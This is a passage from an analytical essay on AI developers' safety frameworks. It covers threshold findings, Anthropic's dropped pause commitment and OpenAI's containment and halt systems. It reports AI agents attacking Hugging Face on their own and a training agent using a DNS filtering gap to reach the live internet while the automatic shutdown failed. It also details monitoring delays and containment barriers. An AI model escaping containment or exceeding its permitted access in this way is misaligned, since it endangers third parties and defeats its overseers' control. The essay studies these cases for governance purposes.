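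The evidence on autonomy was mixed. US government testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that its network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the framework's definition requires a model to be able to carry out something like a whole cyberattack alone, and the model had failed Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but it was inconsistent about the burden of proof, which it reversed on the one question where a "yes" would have required safeguards it did not have.

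### The Critical level and Astra

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity has had the same wording since April 2025. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws and build working "exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 edition, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and said that Critical sounded extremely high.

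For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 edition contains no such standard. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, several specialists thought a danger threshold had been crossed. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) quotes Calvin as saying that the unreleased model "looks awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the criteria, but saw room for dispute over the phrase "all severity levels", which might have required the agents to show a more serious exploit, such as one that takes over the core of an operating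 system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

Johnston's doubt affects only the criterion about exploits in many systems, which the July attack probably didn't meet, since its only known victim was one company. The attack better fits the criterion about novel attacks, which sets no minimum number of victims or level of severity, because the agents chose their own target and worked out how to reach it. But the framework does not define "novel" or "hardened", so OpenAI could reject this reading without contradicting its own text.

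On 7 August OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack. It did not explain why the attack fell short of Critical, and it did not name the research model responsible for most of the activity. In the same post, OpenAI announced doubts about Astra. These came from separate tests, since Astra had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. However, the framework uses the word "halt", and OpenAI's pause was only partial.

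On 18 August OpenAI still called its evidence "preliminary". It supported its firm finding of 1 September with results from further tests. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and during that test Astra discovered and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

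That is strong evidence of skill, and it includes the serious kind of exploit that Johnston had mentioned. But a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could have decided that its threshold had not been crossed. It seems to have read the wording less strictly than it could have. Its treatment of the July incident is harder to understand by comparison, because the models had broken into a real company.

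The rating also matters less in law than it does in OpenAI's voluntary framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, repeats the Critical wording for cybersecurity almost exactly but does not tell OpenAI to halt development. It commits OpenAI only to not deploying a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable.

### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

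In all these cases, the company that made the finding also bore the consequences. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes this, adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

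Even an honest company might wait too long to find that a threshold has been crossed. Suppose that the finding's only cost is $100 million in delay to the company, and that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm without safeguards and none with them. Society then gains from the finding if the chance of danger exceeds 1%. But if the company would bear only $500 million of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it gains only if the chance exceeds 20%. Between 1% and 20%, the company saves money by waiting for more evidence. The 12% in the biology example falls inside that range.

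The company can delay declaring that the threshold has been crossed without lying. It can choose how hard the tests are, decide how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, ask for another in-depth investigation, or read an unclear clause in its own favour. Each choice can be defensible by itself, which makes the bias hard for an outsider to prove.

Companies do not always give in to this incentive. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on incomplete evidence and announced its doubts about Astra before the stricter controls were in place. But it made its firmest findings when they were least disruptive. When it rated GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it had already built the safeguards against misuse that a High rating required, and it decided that the one safeguard it lacked did not apply. On 1 September, four days after restarting a large training run for future versions of Astra,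 it announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

This could be innocent. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so a well-run process would often have them ready by the time of the finding. Two cases are too few to tell whether OpenAI prepared well or timed the finding to suit itself.

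### Changing who benefits from doubt

The simplest remedy is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the company cannot rule that out. OpenAI has done this several times. In December 2025 it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high'" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months, so waiting for certainty would have left little time to prepare. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this caution as past practice and does not commit OpenAI to continuing it.

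Caution works best when safeguards impose little burden, and even at the High level they impose some. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the model responses that OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect. Many false alarms of this kind affect people doing legitimate security work. At the Critical level, where the company is supposed to stop development, a strict rule would be far more burdensome, because a company may never be able to rule out every danger in a very capable model. It would then have a strong reason to adopt tests that make dangers easy to rule out. The dispute over autonomy also showed that the rule has to apply to every condition in a clause, because otherwise the company can be cautious about one condition and lax about another.

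Another remedy is to have someone outside the company decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Outsiders already supply evidence. Irregular and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies all examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, but OpenAI decided what the results meant. Anthropic's new policy goes a little further by requiring outside experts to review its risk reports publicly in certain circumstances. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and when it announced the policy, it said its current models did not yet require a review.

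An outside judge would have less reason to deny that a threshold had been crossed, but would face the same ambiguous evidence. A judge who loses nothing from a delay might also be too quick to decide that it had been crossed. No judge can apply "novel" or "hardened" consistently without a definition, so Gallagher wants outsiders to write the standards as well, and points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has objected that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A specialist board could revise its definitions faster than a legislature, but nobody has yet created one for AI.

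A deadline would deal with delay more directly. If a company had not ruled out that it had crossed a threshold within a set time after a warning score, the threshold would count as crossed. With a 14-day limit starting on 7 August, Astra would have counted as Critical on 21 August, a week before the large training run restarted. OpenAI says it had new safety requirements in place before that restart, so the rule might have changed only the run's official status.

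A six-month limit would have mattered more for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework listed long-range autonomy as a subject for further research in April 2025, and ten months later the company still had no robust test for it. Under the limit, OpenAI would have had to assume from October 2025 that its models were autonomous unless it could show otherwise. The misalignment safeguards would then have been due in February 2026, even on OpenAI's own reading of the clause.

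A deadline can also lead the developer to conclude too hastily that the threshold hasn't been crossed, so it needs a rule about what evidence that conclusion requires, and preferably an outsider who has to accept the evidence. Unless the plan also fixes the testing dates, the developer could push back the deadline by postponing the first test. For slow biology studies, the deadline would nearly always pass before the results arrived. The stricter safeguards would stay in place until then, which would give the developer a reason to pay for faster studies.

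## Why a company may abandon its own commitment

Rules about evidence and deadlines bind a company only while they remain in its plan, and a company that wrote its own plan can rewrite it. It may do so even if it made its promises sincerely. Economists have a standard explanation for why such promises fail, and it fits much of what happened to Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause, the best-known promise in AI safety.

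### When a promise stops being worth keeping

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the explanation in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But if the houses go up anyway, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People who foresee this build houses there, and the government pays for the defences. The government meant what it announced, and it learned nothing new before changing course. Economists call it time inconsistency when a promise that was worth making is no longer worth keeping by the time it falls due.

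Suppose an AI company promises to pause if it lacks the safeguards for its next model, and it then finds that it lacks them. If it pauses, it will lose 10 units of value through lost sales and lost ground to rivals. If it breaks its promise, it will lose 4 through bad press and departing staff. The company breaks its promise because it loses 6 less that way. An outside penalty of more than 6 reverses the choice. With a penalty of 7, for example, the company would lose 11 by breaking its promise and still lose 10 by pausing. If the company has only a 50% chance of being penalized, the penalty must exceed 12.

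An honest company facing a sceptical audience is better off with such a penalty. Suppose the promise immediately brings in 5, in trust and recruits, and there is a 20% chance of having to pause. A company that keeps its word can expect to gain 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 3. One that plans to break its word can expect 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.2, as long as people believe the promise. But people who can do the same calculation will not believe it, and the company will not gain the 5. The penalty makes the promise believable, so the company can still expect to gain 3.

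The economist Thomas Schelling described the remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argues that people can gain by giving up options in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has reason to think it will fight. Such commitment devices work only if those they bind cannot undo them. A penalty of 7 for breaking a policy is useless if the company can first amend the policy for the same 4 in bad press.

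How much a company loses by pausing also depends on its rivals. If they pause too, the loss might fall from 10 to 3, and the company would then keep its promise even without a penalty for breaking it.

### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for ASL-4, but committed to doing so before its models reached ASL-3.

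The promise to pause followed from this scheme. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said that the levels "implicitly" required it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. It told the British government the same thing in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

Anthropic described the policy as a framework "that will evolve over time", so it was open about the possibility of changes. The policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic depart from it. According to GovAI, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

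Some of Anthropic's staff described the policy as much firmer than that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase describes a commitment device and refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic, however, could release itself from its policy.

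### A wider escape clause and a kept promise

Version 2, published in October 2024, opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept that wording until 2026. But version 2 also widened the escape clause, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

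This was a large change, because an emergency on the scale described in the first clause might never happen, whereas careless competitors are common in a competitive industry. The new clause still restrained the company in one way, since it applied only after a competitor had acted carelessly.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, so it made more sense to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. About two months later, its promise to switch on the ASL-3 safeguards fell due for the first time, and the company kept it.

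Anthropic found that it could meet this standard alone and at reasonable cost. In the terms of the example, keeping the promise cost less than breaking it, so the episode does not show what the company would have done if a pause had been expensive. But the policy did lead its engineers to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy made such safeguards a requirement for a launch, which gave a large and growing organisation a reason to finish them.

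The policy also spread, first to other companies' frameworks and then into law, and some companies added comparable filters for biological weapons. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened anyway, since governments were also pressing companies for safety plans in 2023. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic of the policy, credits Anthropic for both the frameworks and the laws but calls the gain in safeguards modest.

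### Version 3.0

By early 2026 Anthropic was getting close to triggering the next duties under its old policy. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

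Two weeks later, on 24 February, it published version 3.0, which removed the threshold, the duty attached to it and the promise to pause.

Opus 4.6 probably did not cause the change, although the timing looks bad. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls staff discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025, and many of them could read drafts for at least three months before it came out. The work behind the duty also continued, since Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest models and published one for Opus 4.6. But the early discussions are a problem in another way, because Anthropic released versions 2.1 and 2.2 after January 2025 and so was still publishing the old commitment while its staff discussed how to replace it.

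The most demanding safeguards remain only as recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that standard would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan at that point, which does not require it to stop, is to run ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish what it finds.

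Two new documents partly fill the gap. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, though it says it will "strive to avoid" weakening one just because it cannot meet it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

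Early results from the Roadmap are fairly good. By April Anthropic had met two of the goals, though one was only to launch some research projects. A harder goal was to build a system that could get round Anthropic's filters better than all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. So a company can make progress on goals that don't bind it. But Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach, and it judges for itself whether it has met them.

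The new policy also makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
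- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay as needed to do so.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments give Anthropic no duty to delay in the case that worries people most, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The second commitment can also easily fail to apply, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic judges that evidence. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of supplying the evidence, the commitment would apply only 41% of the time.

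### Four revisions in five months

Readers soon noticed that the new text did not make clear whether Anthropic would pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company could still do so. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the reviewers.

Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help a moderately well-funded team with expert backing. It now covers only models that could replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, which is harder. But it also now includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, rather than only those that could do far more.

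Version 3.4, in July, raised the threshold for automated research. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it enough that overall progress is no faster. The same version narrowed access to the complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200, and required the company to disclose when it removes material from the public copies. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

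### The threshold arrives

The research threshold soon stopped being hypothetical. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In the policy's example, normal progress is equivalent to making training nine times larger each year, so twice that rate is equivalent to making it 81 times larger (9²).

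Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Whether Anthropic had met the threshold had been a close judgment for months. METR calculated that figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's August report implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate.

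The old policy's promise to pause would have mattered most at roughly this point, because its highest levels called for security that could stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model. Anthropic had no general duty to stop under the new policy. Yet on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently held back the general release of new models until its misuse filters improved, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

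Within nine months of dropping the promise, Anthropic did roughly what the promise was meant to ensure. This supports the company's view that it can show restraint without a rule. But Anthropic itself chose the length of the delay, and it will decide in January whether its progress is good enough to resume. If it had carried on without a delay, outsiders would have had no grounds to complain.

It is also unclear how much the delay cost. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A share price reflects many things, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. OpenAI had paused some of its own training in September, which would have made a delay less risky for Anthropic. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended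 period and the pause was "importantly costly". A six-week delay followed by a rise in the share price probably does not meet that test.

### Anthropic's case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. In June 2026 Anthropic made the same argument about pauses in general, saying that a lone pause would mostly put whoever kept going in the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

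The argument has some force, but how much depends on the length of the pause. A six-week pause would give competitors little advantage, while a two-year pause might leave a company unable to catch up. The argument also assumes that the companies taking the lead would be less careful, and Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The bigger problem is that every leading company can reason this way. If they all do, none will pause, even if each would prefer that they all pause together.

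Anthropic also argues that one company cannot meet the highest standards alone. RAND describes its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act, but this mostly hadn't happened, partly because the test results were so ambiguous.

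A company may also abandon a commitment because it was a bad one. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that a company cannot know enough in advance to choose binding rules well. Thomas agrees that precise thresholds set years ahead lead a company to work on the wrong things, but admits to "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version. The risk of choosing badly is the best reason to be wary of commitment devices in general, because a company that cannot undo a bad promise has to carry it out.

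### What the critics say

The harshest critics argue that a promise dropped when it starts to constrain a company was never a promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, could recall only one exception to a pattern in which AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive later, then back out "as soon as the bill comes due". This slightly overstates the case against Anthropic, which did keep its commitment in May 2025, when the burden was small.

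Many critics object that Anthropic had already benefited from its commitment to pause when it abandoned it. They do not think the company should have paused just because it had said it would, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues that the company and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. In the terms of the example, Anthropic received the 5 in trust and recruits, then withdrew the commitment before anyone could ask for the 10.

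Thomas concedes that much of the 2023 text, and many statements by employees, gave a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified, and calls this poor judgement. But Thomas rejects the charge about regulation, arguing that precise thresholds were tried voluntarily to find out whether they worked before a legislature fixed them in law, and that they did not work very well.

Anthropic may have abandoned its commitment because of time inconsistency or because it learned something new. In Kydland and Prescott's account, time inconsistency can occur without anything new happening, whereas Anthropic points to several discoveries. Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, says the company misjudged how favourable the politics would be by 2026, which is plausible. But competition was no surprise, since the first version of the commitment had an exception for a reckless rival. Habryka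 and Yudkowsky were also among those who doubted from early on that the commitments would hold. If the commitment depended on favourable politics, Anthropic should have said so in 2023.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI side with Anthropic, somewhat reluctantly. They think the company had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better for a company to state its limits than to make promises it will not keep, and because they had never thought a pause likely.

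They still acknowledge real losses. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and a report in which the company admits high risk but defends a release will not have the same effect. Some people no longer trust the company's word. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding anything in return. Anthropic could also have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

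Williams and Freund also point out that a company that blames competition should campaign hard for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI development, though he still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How rivals' frameworks treat competition

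By the spring of 2025, other companies had included quite different provisions about competitors in their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

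Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and warns that the company's own adoption may depend on what others do. It names no event that must happen before the company can drop these safeguards, and sets no minimum level for them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took a similar position a year later.

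Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the highest level of risk only if it would uniquely make a catastrophic outcome possible. If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model may never reach that level, so Meta could proceed without breaking its commitment or announcing a change to it.

Of these, OpenAI's clause is the hardest to abuse, since the company has to explain itself in public. But requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's still offers limited protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless competitor's rate 2. If the other conditions are met, OpenAI may drop to 3 and still comply. The least careful company would then set the standard for everyone with a clause like this. Anthropic gave that outcome as its reason for abandoning the promise to pause.

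## Being able to act: authority, staff and practice

A company that intends to keep its promise to stop a dangerous model must also be able to. Someone needs the authority to give the order at any hour, even if colleagues with deadlines object, and the order has to reach every computer running the model. The company also needs people and computing power to find and fix the problem. It needs practice too, because an untried procedure usually contains mistakes. OpenAI discovered some of its own in 2026, when it twice paused work on its strongest models.

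### How OpenAI stops a model now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is weak, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release.

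During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training in good behaviour to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring. Frontier models train without live internet access, behind three barriers: a restricted software environment, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer underneath, and a boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

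OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does the stopping. The system connects to every research job that runs a model, and it halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the output also stops. The halt works on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. The delay occurs because the servers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

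Containment protects less once OpenAI's employees use a model in their daily work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

### The August pause

Few of these arrangements existed when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each job before letting it resume.

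The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August covered only some of its training. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. Safety research moved to the more secure environments first, and many jobs involving Astra, the model with possibly Critical hacking skills, were still queued to move. How long work stayed paused therefore depended partly on how fast engineers could rebuild the environments.

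OpenAI also changed who could stop a model. Its safety framework leaves the decision to the company's leaders. That may work for a release, but it is too slow when a model is breaking out. Under the August rules, an alarm about a likely serious breach goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is sensible, but because three teams share the duty, it is unclear which person must act if the others hesitate.

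### The stop that failed

A test came on 20 September, when an agent doing search tasks in a training run sent a question to a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found and used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert counted as a likely serious breach, that delay was five times the limit OpenAI had announced a month earlier.

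Detection was much faster in September than in July, when OpenAI's own alarm went off about nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The weak point in September was the delay between detecting the agent and stopping it. The agent had up to 168 minutes (15 + 3 + 150) from its first contact with the chatbot. With the same detection time and an automatic halt that takes 35 seconds, it would have had less than 16 minutes, or about 46 if staff first used their full 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Making the halt instant would barely change either figure, so faster detection and faster decisions now matter more than a faster halt.

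OpenAI first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, although it announced the wider stop only on 25 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, noted that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. The company therefore kept its revenue but lost research time.

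Before resuming training, OpenAI blocked the gap in two independent layers. It also abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more work on the model's behaviour. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training and that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, as it did in September, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

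### Safety cases

OpenAI had a written "safety case" for the September run. According to the incident report, it assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second was true. The safety case also depended on a third assumption, that a detected run would stop, which was also false.

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share them, and consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing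 any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

Writing down an assumption shows engineers what to test. In the September escape, a test of the DNS filter could have found the gap. But a safety case does not protect against an assumption its author has overlooked, and the author is usually the company that wants to proceed.

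### Whether the framework or the incidents produced the changes

Most of the new measures seem to have been responses to the incidents. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the July attack, before it announced any doubts about Astra. An escape set off the September pause, without any new finding about a threshold. The framework required safeguards during development of a Critical model, but it did not describe offline training, a 30-minute rule or a central halt. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework.

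The framework did have some effect. Once OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all of the model's work with tools, not just training and tests. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, adds that Astra had to pass a mandatory behaviour test before wider use inside the company. The framework had also given OpenAI a reason to test Astra's hacking skills.

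OpenAI seems to have learned from two failures what it needed to build, because the framework covered only when to worry. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the framework requires OpenAI to slow or stop work it cannot safeguard. Eleven days later, the company had that duty in writing, but its shutdown did not work.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise of resources. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike were to lead the team.

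Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received close to its promised share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce even if a court could have heard the case. OpenAI did not say whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end, so it could answer an early complaint by pointing to later years. "Secured to date" also fixed the amount in 2023. If a company's computing capacity triples each year, then after three years 20% of the original capacity is

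0.20 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.7%

of what the company has by then. A reader who remembered only "20%" would have expected far more.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 also takes about 20% of computing power, but only of the power used to run the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose how much of its total computing power this covers. If the monitored jobs used a quarter of the total, monitoring would take 5% of it. This arrangement is still more reliable than the 2023 promise because monitoring is a condition of running the job. Its budget therefore grows with the risky work, and no separate team has to ask for it.

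Companies can also reassign staff quickly when they want to. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its models entered outside systems. Such a transfer helps with repairs but comes too late to prevent the incident.

### What regulators can do with their staff

Regulators have to build the same capacity with less money and less access. In May 2024, the European Commission set out a structure for its AI Office with more than 140 planned staff in five units. One unit was for AI safety and another for regulation and compliance. The others had jobs such as supporting research and encouraging companies to use AI, so fewer people can examine a frontier model than the total suggests.

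The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and, since August 2026, fine the developers of general-purpose models. But each evaluation needs specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. If the office can examine only a few models in depth, it has to rely on what the companies tell it about the rest.

California's SB 53 sends AI incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which is best known for coordinating the response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The office has a cybersecurity centre and is used to receiving urgent calls. But the law sets no minimum number of AI specialists for the office and gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or order a halt. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. New York's law puts a dedicated AI office inside the state's financial regulator, but it doesn't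 take effect until January 2027.

Even with more staff, a regulator could not intervene during an event like the September escape, because it lasted less than three hours and California's shortest reporting deadline is 24 hours. Regulators can do more beforehand by checking that a company's halt mechanism works and that someone is on duty to use it. These checks require technical skill.

### Plans that mainly reassure

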